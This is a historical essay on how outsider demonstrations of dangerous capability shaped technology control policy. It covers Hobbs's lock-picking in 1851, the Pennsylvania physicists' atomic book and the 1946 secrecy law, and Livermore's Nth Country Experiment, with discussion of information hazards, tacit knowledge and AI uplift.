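# How outsider demonstrations of dangerous capability have changed technology control policy

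## What an outsider demonstration is and how it can change policy

In an outsider demonstration, people without privileged access show that a dangerous capability is easier to reach than officials had assumed. Privileged access here means a security clearance, a job in a weapons programme, or lawful use of materials that the state keeps under guard. Since 1945, physicists, students, cryptographers, virologists and testers of AI systems have all given such demonstrations. Governments later tightened secrecy, put more guards around nuclear material, relaxed controls on encryption, wrote rules for companies that make DNA to order, or changed nothing. The order of events is usually easy to establish, but it is much harder to tell whether the demonstration caused the change, because officials often had other reasons to act.

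An outsider's feat counts as an outsider demonstration only if someone in authority had believed it was difficult. The feat challenges that belief and, usually, a rule that officials based on it.

### Leaks, official tests and warnings

An outsider demonstration shows how far a capable person can get without access to secret information, whereas a leak carries that information out from the inside. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, for example, leaked documents from the wartime American bomb project to the Soviet Union, which still needed four years to build the industry the plans required, as Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). Those documents described what the Americans had done, but not how far an outsider could get without them. A government responds to a leak by reviewing its vetting, but after an outsider demonstration it has to ask how much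 protection the secrecy provided.

In an official test, the government picks the question, chooses the testers and decides who reads the result. It may learn the same thing it would have learned from an outsider's demonstration, but nobody outside can press it to act. The distinction is less clear when officials recruit people with no secret knowledge to see how far they get, as an American weapons laboratory did in the 1960s.

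A warning only asserts that something can be done, and people may not believe it. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American lock salesman, came to London for the Great Exhibition and opened two celebrated locks, made by Bramah and Chubb, that the public thought were unpickable. Until then, writers at *The Times* had believed that Britain had "the best locks in the world" (reprinted in Cabinet 2006). The safe-maker George Price noted in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* (1856) that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, and that very few people knew it. The published explanation had troubled neither firm for more than a decade before the Exhibition, but Hobbs put both on the defensive in a single summer.

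### The picked lock

According to Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock*, Hobbs sold locks by calling on bank managers with his instruments, showing them that their own locks could be opened without a key, and then offering them his employer's.

The manager can ask the customer to keep the trick secret or threaten to sue him, but this helps only until somebody else works it out, as he did, without the bank's help. She can change the lock, or leave it and move the money somewhere better guarded, so that a thief who picks the lock gains nothing. She may also find that a rule no longer serves its purpose. Suppose the bank had forbidden its locksmiths to show anyone the drawings of the lock, to keep burglars out. The customer picked the lock without any drawings, so the rule now hampers only honest repairers, and she could loosen it. Or she can do nothing, perhaps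 because the customer has a rare talent or because burglars would find it easier to break through the wall.

Victorian Britain had several such demonstrations, in the form of lock-picking contests. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a history of these contests, found that some journalists deliberately left out Alfred Charles Hobbs's methods for fear of instructing burglars, while leading firms brought out improved locks. Other people thought nothing needed to change. Hobbs had spent 51 hours over 16 days on the Bramah lock, with sole access to it and an instrument in the keyhole throughout, and several observers held that the lock remained safe for practical purposes. *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (Linda Hall Library, 2021) points out that a lock that takes an expert 51 hours to pick is fairly impregnable.

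Later events favoured the sceptics. Price made numerous enquiries and found no thief who had picked a good modern lock. The gang behind the great railway bullion robbery of 1855 copied the keys. In 1865 burglars in Cornhill, in the City of London, forced open a jeweller's safe without attempting its lock. Churchill suggests that the contests may even have held back better protection, because they kept manufacturers busy with locks while the safes themselves were weak. Hobbs had proved that the locks could be picked, but not that thieves would pick them or that picking was the easiest way in, and a maker who fixed only the part Hobbs attacked could end up protecting the wrong one. Hobbs also had his own locks to sell, and soon after the Exhibition another American, Linus Yale, picked the model that Hobbs's firm had shown there.

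### Four control points

A policy's control point is what it acts on. The policies in this history act on information, materials and equipment, people, or the release of a product. Secrecy laws and limits on publication act on information, while guards, licences and inspections act on materials and equipment. Vetting acts on people, as did the American programmes, which Dennis mentions, to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. Under release controls, a company or regulator decides whether to release a finished product, such as encryption software or an AI model, and to whom.

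Nuclear weapons show the difference between these points unusually clearly, because a bomb needs both a design and fissile material, which have little in common. Fissile material here means plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and no nuclear weapon can be made without at least one of them. The atoms of these materials split when neutrons strike them, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split other atoms. A design is knowledge that fits on paper, and anyone with a copy can make another.

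Producing the fissile material for a bomb, by contrast, takes an industry. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a weapon requires, and the rest is almost identical to it chemically, so separating the two is difficult and expensive. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so states make it in reactors and then extract it from spent fuel so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely, behind heavy shielding. For these reasons, *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American scientific advocacy group, ranks the shortage of usable material first among the constraints on building a bomb. Because the material comes from a limited number of large plants, governments can fence it, weigh it and account for it. The guards, accounting and inspections that protect it from theft or diversion are called safeguards. The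 International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert their civilian stocks to weapons, while each state is responsible for protecting its own material from thieves.

Analysts also treat producing the uranium and building the weapon as separate requirements. "Breakout time", a common estimate of how close a country is to a bomb, covers only the time needed to produce enough enriched uranium. Building the weapon itself takes other technologies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How do countries create nuclear weapons*.

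The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provides for separate programmes to control information and material. One controls and declassifies Restricted Data, and the other gives the government control of "special nuclear material", the statute's term for plutonium and enriched uranium. Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has released them. The definition doesn't require that the government produced the data, so it can cover something an outsider has worked out alone.

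Someone who draws a plausible bomb on paper has exposed a weakness in the control of information, but he does not have a bomb and has not exposed a weakness in the control of nuclear material. A government may respond by guarding its documents more closely. It may also decide that keeping designs secret offers little protection, and spend its money on safeguarding the material.

### Information hazards

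Anyone who hears of a demonstration learns something true from it, including people the demonstrator would rather not help. The vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom excluded harm from falsehoods and sorted information hazards into many types.

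A data hazard comes from specific content, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Measured drawings of Hobbs's instruments for opening the Bramah lock would be one example. An idea hazard comes from a general notion, which can be enough to guide someone with the skill to work out the details. Bostrom observed that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try to repeat it. When news spread that Hobbs had opened the lock, locksmiths across Europe learned that the attempt was not hopeless. An outsider who withholds every technical detail therefore still creates some idea hazard, though the added hazard may be slight where officials and rivals already believe the thing is possible.

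An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public. Bostrom reasons that a person who means harm must search a vast number of possible methods, and whoever singles out a potent one has done part of that search for them. The neglected page of the *Britannica* is an example. Prior publication is therefore a weaker defence than it first appears. The problem also arises in ordinary research. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), on the ethics of studying a public archive of scientific papers, recounts that Pennekamp and colleagues withheld their analysis code so that nobody could use it to find submissions containing sensitive information.

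*Information Hazards* predates the current concern with AI models, and *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) adapted its categories to machine learning. The later paper adds a "product hazard", which arises when research produces software that people can use directly for harm. It also distinguishes whom each hazard helps. Finished software helps people with almost no technical ability, detailed data help people with some, and attention to the technology helps people who had not realised that it could serve their purpose. This distinction matters when choosing where to apply controls, because a secrecy rule does little about a program that anyone can download and run.

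Suppressing an idea can also be dangerous, because an adversary who discovers that officials are hiding it may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example of a clumsy attempt is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, since ignorance has its own dangers, but he did not claim to have settled which cases those are. The dispute over publishing is older than the term "information hazard". In his *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Charles Tomlinson argued that rogues knew more about locks than any author could teach them.

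### Tacit knowledge and uplift

This is less alarming because reading about the method is not enough to use it. Price wrote that Hobbs had taught every lock-picker in England the method, "if he possesses the requisite tools and fingers". The manual skill is the hard part. In 1854, while working on a third maker's lock, Hobbs held the end of a wire against one of his teeth because he could feel the faint vibration better that way than with his hand. He still failed to open the lock within the 24 hours allowed.

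Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and contact with experts, and that written instructions do not convey. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes it as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the concept, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, now a routine way of copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory tended to have one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and today's users need only learn to operate it. Because the barrier created by tacit knowledge can shrink in this way, a judgement that a published method is harmless because few people can carry it out may not hold for long.

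In weapons work the barrier has been high. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that physicists on the wartime bomb project expected the material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because the design would be too easy, but the laboratory eventually employed several thousand people. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. Dennis attributes the failures to missing skill. He also notes that the newcomers had insisted on novel designs and materials, so the failures may have come from ambition rather than inexperience. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme and raises its cost but is unlikely to stop it.

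Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than the same person could do with other sources. Suppose six in ten beginners can fix slipping bicycle gears using a manual and some videos, and seven in ten can do it using an AI system. The uplift is the extra one in ten, however good the system's instructions were. Researchers compare two similar groups because nobody can be a beginner twice. A tester who gets an AI model to answer a dangerous question has learned something about the model's restrictions. She has not measured uplift, because the answer may also be in a library and because a correct answer does not give someone the practical skill to use it.

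### Judging whether a demonstration caused a change

Three questions help to decide whether a demonstration caused a later rule change. The locks of 1851 are a convenient case to try them on, because British inventors filed many lock patents in the years after Hobbs's success.

One sign that a demonstration influenced policy is that the official record cites it, for example in a law's stated findings, a hearing or an internal memorandum. For the locks, the nearest equivalent is the patent specifications. Churchill surveyed them and found several designs aimed at Hobbs's particular method, which is good evidence that his demonstration influenced those designs. However, officials may cite a vivid case to win support for a decision they have already made, or leave out an embarrassing one that influenced them.

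A change that follows a demonstration may already have been under way. Locksmiths, for example, had been refining the newer type of lock since the 1770s, and some of the designs of the 1850s would surely have appeared even if Hobbs had stayed at home. In government, a draft bill, budget request or committee that predates the demonstration suggests that the change had already begun. Even then, the outsider may have hastened the measure or altered its terms.

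Parliament also reformed the patent system in 1852, which encouraged applications of every sort, and the economy improved during the decade. Hobbs's success had little immediate effect on Chubb's sales. The firm's trade roughly doubled in value between 1850–51 and 1860–61, but general prosperity could explain that at least as well as publicity. Churchill nevertheless concludes that the rush to patent owed much to the contests. That is a reasonable judgement, though nobody can separate the contests' effect from those of the new patent law and the stronger economy.

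## The Pennsylvania physicists and the first secrecy law, 1945–1948

In the autumn of 1945, nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried to work out from published sources how the atomic bomb functioned. They had spent the war on radar research and had not worked on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, so no secrecy agreement bound them. They meant to publish the result to show that keeping science secret was futile. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces their manuscript through the government's files. The manuscript was the first work from outside the project that the army's Declassification Office had to judge, and it arrived while Congress was still writing the country's first law on atomic secrets.

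### The Smyth report and the seminars

The group started from a government technical history of the Manhattan Project, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011), the government's bookseller, the Superintendent of Documents, sold it to the public. The Nuclear Museum says it outlined the secret laboratories and production sites and the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. The project's own scientists could also learn from it how much they could safely talk about. It barely mentioned plutonium chemistry, which was central to the wartime work, and Smyth was deliberately vague about the weapon itself. Publishing some facts can help to protect others, and a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted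 Data* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes his remark that disclosure "could be a form of control as well".

William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics, led the Pennsylvania group of five faculty members and four graduate students, the youngest of them 22. Each member gave seminars on one subject. Margaret Lewis, an astronomer by training, took the elements heavier than uranium, the chemist Knut Krieger took plutonium, and Park Miller took fission by fast neutrons, including the bomb. The group deliberately assigned subjects to people who were not experts on them, because a success by experts would have shown little about what other people could do. They read the large prewar literature on fission alongside the Smyth report, and relied on their own reasoning where the report stopped.

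Early in 1946 the physicists compiled their notes into a book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*. Gaylord Harnwell, who chaired the physics department, wrote in the introduction that any physicist, whether American, Russian or Chinese, could have learned the same things by working through the Smyth report and the recent journals.

The officials' alarm is good evidence that the physicists had reached at least one idea that the project still held secret. The quality of the rest is less certain. Wellerstein, a historian and not a physicist, suspects that the rest of the weapons chapter revealed more of their ignorance than of their knowledge. The physicists themselves admitted that some of their estimates depended on very good measurements, which nobody could replace with theory.

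### The manuscript in official hands

The publisher, McGraw-Hill, showed the manuscript to two "competent critics", who thought the War Department would probably consider parts of it classified. The authors responded by holding a press conference against scientific censorship, where Miller said the Manhattan Project would be exceeding its authority if it objected. The project's censors had not yet seen the book. The authors then agreed to send the War Department a copy and asked it to confirm its public position that summaries of unclassified publications, with basic scientific comment, were not restricted.

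Groves's office passed the copy to the Declassification Office, which existed so that project scientists could publish their wartime research. Its reviewers checked the scientists' articles against written guides, and it had no procedure for work by anyone else. It sent the most troublesome chapters to Los Alamos, where Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, and John Manley, the chief reviewer for weapon design, found that chapter 11, which grew out of one of Miller's seminars, clearly violated their guides.

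Bradbury still advised the government not to intervene. In a teletype of 23 May 1946, he explained that officials could ask the authors to leave out a whole topic, but any more specific request would reveal something. He expected such cases to arise often, and he thought the War Department should "neither give sanction nor denial" to publication, saying only that the manuscript did not involve the project's work.

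Groves accepted only part of this advice. The War Department would neither approve nor disapprove of the book, but because the authors had submitted it, officials would tell them of any national security objections. William Hutchinson, the head of the Declassification Office, went to Philadelphia twice in July and claimed that the authors had seen secret reports. He argued that they could not otherwise have known the rate at which the project had produced plutonium, or a technical word that was taboo inside it. Stephens replied that the rate came from the physicist Niels Bohr, whom *The New York Times* had quoted, and that the word was in Webster's dictionary. He and Miller offered to rewrite the section on bomb design, which satisfied Hutchinson but not Groves, who wanted the section removed. The War Department would give the authors a letter clearing the book if they removed it, and would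 write to their publisher to object if they refused.

They removed the passage on condition that Groves personally write that they were not under suspicion. The clearance came, but in October Groves declined to write the letter, saying he did not know enough and had accused nobody. A child of Bernard Goodman, the group's youngest member, later wrote in Princeton Alumni Weekly that the government had not censored the physicists but had persuaded them to drop the passage. That is a fair description of the legal position, since the War Department had no clear power to order the cut, but the threat of a letter to the publisher was a large part of the persuasion.

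### "All data"

President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August 1946, and it took effect the following January. It moved atomic energy from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members. The Act controlled both material and information. The commission owned all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and could not give any applicant enough of either for a bomb. The Act also created the category of Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on atomic energy that the government had not released. The 1954 Act later kept this definition almost unchanged.

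During the war, officials had assumed that atomic secrecy covered only information generated by government employees. Read literally, the Act's phrase "all data" also covered the calculations of a professor who had never worked for the government. But under the same section, the commission was to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms", and the Act listed the support of private research among its purposes.

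The penalties applied only to people who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with "reason to believe" that the data would do either. A death sentence required an intent to injure the country and a jury's recommendation, and no prosecution could begin without the Attorney General's express direction. A physicist with a book in press had most to fear from the "reason to believe" clause, which carried up to ten years in prison. Authors who thought that Soviet physicists could work everything out anyway could offer that as a defence, but a jury might have rejected it.

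Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American classification system, explains that this definition gave rise to the doctrine that atomic information is "born classified". Information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it originates, and the government can change its status only by releasing it. A private person without a security clearance could thus produce data that she then had no right to possess.

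The commission's lawyers discussed the problem with the Justice Department. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark wrote that Congress had probably meant to cover private work too. He conceded that this reading was "not lacking in difficulties" and that an amendment could remove the doubt. The commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which did nothing. No court took up the question until the *Progressive* magazine case of 1979.

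### The hunt for copies

In January 1947, as the commission took over the Pennsylvania file, William Parsons, the weapons officer on the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, visited the university for a ceremony. Over drinks, some of the younger physicists told him proudly about their colleagues' book. Parsons suspected that the authors had tried out their guesses on physicists who had left Los Alamos and learned from the conversation which ones were correct. He called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". If he was right, the book relied partly on inside knowledge, even though its authors were outsiders. But he had only a suspicion, and Stephens had already named public sources for the two details Hutchinson thought most incriminating.

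Parsons took the original chapter from the project's files, unaware that the authors had agreed to cut it, and warned that the commissioners might be liable if it was published. Stephens explained to Robert Bacher, a commissioner and physicist, that it had been cut. But if the chapter was Restricted Data, so was every copy of the first draft. The authors had sent out 30 or 40 copies of the manuscript and seminar notes, and the publisher had apparently lost the list of recipients. An agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) suggested that Stephens write the list out from memory. Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to the people on it. He also asked Bacher exactly which items the commission objected to and why, which by Bradbury's reasoning no official could safely answer.

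The FBI searched for the missing copies in 1948. Someone has torn the relevant pages out of a copy at the Library of Congress. Wellerstein suspects the FBI but has no hard evidence.

Another publisher was interested in the book but wanted the commission's approval. Stephens was reluctant to ask for it, since asking had caused the trouble in the first place. In February 1948 the commission refused approval because the text did not seem to match the understanding of July 1946. The book finally appeared late that year, with chapter 11 breaking off abruptly. Its contents were no longer new. One of the few journals to announce it called it a review of known facts, and it apparently received no reviews. Its only recorded effect on an author's career came when the commission held a security clearance hearing on Robert Vought, who had worked on the book as a graduate student. The commission counted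 his part in the project against him, and Stephens had to testify that the affair was a tempest in a teapot.

### Confirmation by censorship

Bradbury had seen that an official objection to a claim confirms it to everyone who hears of the objection. This effect, confirmation by censorship, requires that the claim be uncertain beforehand. Officials must know the truth and object to correct claims more often than to mistaken ones. The objection must also reach people who would otherwise have remained in doubt.

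Suppose a reader gives an outsider's guess a 50 percent chance of being right, and officials object to 90 percent of correct guesses and 10 percent of wrong ones. An objection should raise her estimate to 90 percent, and silence from officials who she knows have read the guess should lower it to 10 percent. Her estimate stays at 50 percent only if officials treat right and wrong guesses alike, and the simplest way to do that is never to comment. The policy works only if officials follow it consistently, because an official who declines to comment on correct guesses but dismisses wrong ones reveals as much as a censor does.

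Efforts to keep research secret had already drawn attention to it once in this way. From 1940 American physicists withheld their papers on fission to avoid helping Germany. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that the leading physicists' names had disappeared from the journals, concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

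In the Pennsylvania case, the weak premise was the one about who would hear the objection. Hutchinson objected in private, and Groves could reasonably prefer confirming the guess to nine Americans over letting every reader of the book learn it. Bradbury's advice looks better as a rule for the later cases he expected, because an office that ruled on every manuscript would in effect tell outsiders whether their guesses were right, and anyone could submit a manuscript.

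### Whether there was a secret to keep

The Manhattan Project veterans who founded what became FAS held that there was "no secret to be kept". They argued that Soviet scientists were as able as Americans to discover facts about nature. In their view, secrecy could at best slow another country slightly, and it would greatly harm American science because research depends on open communication. The Pennsylvania book was meant to test in practice whether able people could find the facts for themselves.

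Groves did not need to deny that, because Hutchinson reported that the War Department preferred potential enemies to work the idea out for themselves instead of reading it in American publications. The argument was that secrecy would delay them, and the war had supplied some evidence for it. Quist recounts that American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough.

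However, the Germans lacked an accurate number, while the Pennsylvania physicists had an idea, which is harder to protect because a capable person may think of it independently. The deletion probably did not delay the main rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs's leak had already reached Moscow, though Groves did not know it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb well before the American government declassified the idea in 1951. Even among officials, few defended secrecy as a lasting protection. Manley (1950), who had reviewed chapter 11, quoted a declassification committee that doubted whether concealing scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term. The two sides disagreed over how much a few years' delay was worth, which neither could measure.

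### What the book changed

The Pennsylvania physicists wanted less secrecy, and their book did not cause the stricter law that followed. Senator Brien McMahon introduced the atomic energy bill on 20 December 1945, before the group had compiled its manuscript. His draft tried to leave basic science free and restrict only technical information, but his committee gave up the distinction the following spring. Quist attributes the strict final wording to the difficulty of drawing that line, to news of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada, and to fears that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak. Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned the committee that the older law did not cover military information that private people discovered for themselves, which was the Pennsylvania group's situation. But the hearings closed on 4 April 1946, the day *The New York Times* reported the group's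 press conference, and the manuscript had not yet reached the project's censors.

Congress replaced the Act in 1954 and made it easier to release atomic information, chiefly because industry wanted to build reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. The new Act kept the phrase "all data" and added "design" to the definition, so the law now explicitly covered the subject of the deleted section.

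The documents tie the book more closely to the no-comment policy, which Bradbury proposed in direct response to it. The idea was partly old. Wartime censors had relied on the press's voluntary cooperation, and the government had avoided prosecuting newspapers partly because a trial would draw attention to what they had printed. Wellerstein credits the group with lasting effects on the thinking of officials, who accepted its point that clever outsiders could guess secrets but ignored its conclusion that secrecy was therefore useless. He also finds that the no-comment policy generally prevailed through the Cold War largely because few people tested it. The Pennsylvania manuscript seems to have prompted officials to state the policy for the first time, but another manuscript would probably have done so before long.

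The commission also did not always keep to it. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had worked at Los Alamos and so was not an outsider. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the printing plates that carried them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

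## The Nth Country Experiment, 1964–1968

In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and asked them to design an atomic bomb from published sources. The Nth Country Experiment was an official test, in which professional weapon designers set the question, supplied the computers and judged the result. The Pennsylvania group had chosen its own question, and the War Department had tried to keep part of the answer out of print. The Livermore physicists nevertheless started with no more access to nuclear secrets than the Pennsylvania physicists had.

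### The worry about the next country

During the 1950s American intelligence analysts tried to predict which country would follow the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in building nuclear weapons. France became the fourth when it tested a bomb in early 1960. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, analysts then began to write of the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of other states might follow. They feared that each new nuclear state would make the world less stable and weaken American influence. In March 1963 President Kennedy called the prospect of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s the "greatest possible danger and hazard".

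How soon such a world might arrive depended partly on how hard it was to design a bomb without stolen or borrowed secrets. Everyone already knew that a bomb was possible. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear Proliferation*, quotes General Groves's 1945 testimony that the big secret was that "the thing went off", which had told the world's scientists more than anything else could. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explain in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that the work was done because the history of the existing programmes was reasonably well known, but nobody had looked hard at the minimum a small country would need to succeed. Their report contains the talk that two of the young physicists gave to officials, with an introduction by James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapon designer.

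Historians still do not know who at Livermore proposed the experiment or what discussion preceded it. Popular accounts tend to credit the armed forces. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) attributes it to the Pentagon, and in 2003 Burr corrected a British newspaper that had called it an Army project. But Livermore belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and the only visible Army connection is that one participant came to the laboratory as an Army research associate.

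### Rules against hints

The first two recruits were David Dobson, from Berkeley, and David Pipkorn, from the University of Illinois. They held one-year research posts and agreed to spend half their time on the experiment. When the year ended without a finished design, the laboratory reappointed them, and in the spring of 1965 Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined them full time. Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at Livermore. Frank described the three as typical of the physicists the laboratory hired, with little knowledge of reactors and no training in several specialised subjects that weapon designers use.

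The laboratory instructed them to produce a "credible" design for a nuclear explosive with a "militarily significant" yield, or energy release. It did not specify a yield, saying only that a few such weapons should have a significant effect on a small nation's foreign relations.

The participants could read anything unclassified. If they wanted an experiment or a calculation, they described it in writing and Livermore's staff carried it out, using only information and techniques from the open literature. The staff gave them the results of the calculations but not the computer programs.

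The law complicated this arrangement because anything the three worked out about weapons would automatically be classified. The laboratory therefore gave them "Q" clearances, which cover weapon design, and had them work on site, but expected them to avoid every classified document there.

Frank and his colleagues worried most about accidentally giving help. They kept the physicists apart from the rest of the laboratory and let them communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because a designer who heard a good idea might reveal that it was good through what Frank called "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". William Parsons had suspected the Pennsylvania authors of learning from such hints. The support staff also had orders to volunteer nothing. Frank compared them to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that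 the tourist is heading the wrong way.

These precautions were stricter than any an outsider could have arranged, but they may not have been perfect. The experiment's summary report has a section on "possible security leaks" that the physicists noticed inside the laboratory and in print. Government reviewers deleted its substance before releasing the report, so the public can't judge how much any leaks helped.

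### The verdict

The physicists had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and submitted the final one in December 1966. The project had taken about three man-years, almost half of which went into writing the final report and other documents. In February 1967 they changed their prediction of the yield at the last minute, much as real weapon designers did.

The laboratory then staged a "hypothetical test", in which its staff worked out how the device would have behaved and reported the results to the physicists as if it had exploded. On 10 April 1967 the committee gave a small party, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", to celebrate "N = 6". China had become the fifth nuclear power five months into the experiment, so the physicists' hypothetical country counted as the sixth.

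The quality of the design is harder to establish than the party suggests. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, examined the uncensored parts of the summary report and found no evidence that anyone but the physicists expected the design to perform as they predicted. In the few legible sentences of the official critique, the laboratory's reviewers wrote that their own detailed calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted.

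The 1969 report, released to the public later, partly resolves this doubt. Frank told his audiences that the experiment's success was unclassified, and a State Department notice of one briefing referred to "a workable nuclear weapons design". Livermore plainly regarded the design as a success. But the released text does not show how far the yield fell from the prediction, and the reviewers could have expected a useful explosion and still thought the designers overconfident.

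The most quoted verdict comes from Dobson, who recalled more than thirty years later that, after the last briefing at Livermore, Frank took the two physicists aside and told them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein calls the comparison fairly empty, since it could cover a wide range of explosions, and suspects that the real yield would have been low. The timing is also puzzling, because Dobson and colleagues wrote in 1969 that the laboratory had given the physicists test results in April 1967. Frank may have been adding something that he had held back. While the briefings continued, the laboratory wanted to keep the two men's knowledge free of official secrets, so it asked audiences to avoid questions that would reveal any.

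*No Experience Necessary* (Stober 2003), the article that made the experiment widely known, claimed that three young physicists "with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb". Both parts of that claim need correcting. Dobson's doctoral research was on radioactive decay and the magnetism of atomic nuclei, so he knew a good deal of nuclear physics and lacked only knowledge of weapons. Livermore's staff calculated that the bomb would have worked, but a calculation is weaker evidence than an explosion.

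### What the result covers

Officials at the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done it. Frank thought not. Livermore was selective in choosing physicists and even more selective with postdoctoral researchers, looking for proven ability in independent research, and he placed all three participants in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. That quartile still included many people, and a country with a few good universities could probably find three of similar ability. But the experiment tested only one team, so it doesn't show how often such a team would fail.

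The experiment also had no comparison group, unlike later trials that measured how much AI systems help novices. A second team with access to the secret files might have finished in six months or in two years. Without such a team, the result shows that secrecy did not stop three able people, but not how much it slowed them.

Livermore's support made the task easier than it would have been in a small country. The physicists could have calculations run on some of the most advanced computers of the day and experiments done by professional staff. The computing advantage has since disappeared. Wellerstein told Gizmodo in *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* that any modern desktop would far outperform those computers.

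Other conditions made the task harder. A government would not have cut its designers off from colleagues or limited the team to physicists. The reviewers remarked that the participants had been drawn to a scientifically appealing problem, whereas a government might have cared more about quick results. Nobody has worked out whether these conditions mattered more than the ones that made the task easier.

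The experiment's largest omission, a deliberate one, was the production of nuclear material, which Frank called the "first major technical problem" facing an Nth country. The experiment also excluded engineering and fabrication, and it ignored the political obstacles raised by treaties. The physicists produced only a design on paper. No machine shop worked from it, although participants told Stober that one could have.

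The experiment left out the production of fissile material, which an appendix to the summary report identified as the weapon's major expense. The appendix estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. Three man-years of a young physicist's salary is trivial by comparison. The National Security Archive, whose researchers had good reason to emphasise the ease of design, still calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

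### The argument from tacit knowledge

Frank drew a lesson from the experiment that its later fame has obscured. He told his audiences that after the war many people believed in a secret of the atomic bomb that could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. He granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought most technical people would say that knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer and at least as important to a successful design.

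In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi extended this idea to disarmament. They argued that because tacit knowledge exists only in people, it would be lost if the weapon states stopped designing weapons for a generation and the old designers died without successors. The textbooks would survive, and a country could build a bomb again, but it would have to repeat something like the original process of invention. Nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in that qualified sense.

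Much of the evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* cites the Soviet Union's slow progress with Fuchs's documents, although the delay was also due to the effort of producing plutonium in a country ruined by war. Britain is a better example. British scientists had worked on the original bomb at Los Alamos, yet Britain's copy took longer than the Manhattan Project and had a significantly different design.

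MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers, who insisted that their enormous computer programs could not replace judgement. By the mid-1990s only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States. Dennis reports that an American laboratory needs roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into such a designer.

The experiment counts against one version of this argument, that nobody can design a bomb on paper without contact with people who have done it before. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had no such contact, apart from written exchanges with a committee that tried hard not to teach them anything, yet the laboratory judged that they had succeeded.

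That leaves most of MacKenzie and Spinardi's claims intact. The physicists at Los Alamos had mainly underestimated the engineering, which the experiment left out. Livermore's professionals ran the tests and calculations, so the participants benefited from their skill without being taught it. The participants had also spent years in doctoral training, which teaches the unwritten habits of research, and Dennis notes that newcomers to bomb-making still need tacit knowledge from neighbouring fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi never ruled out a crude device. They thought that people willing to take short cuts might build one reasonably quickly, and that South Africa had to some extent done so.

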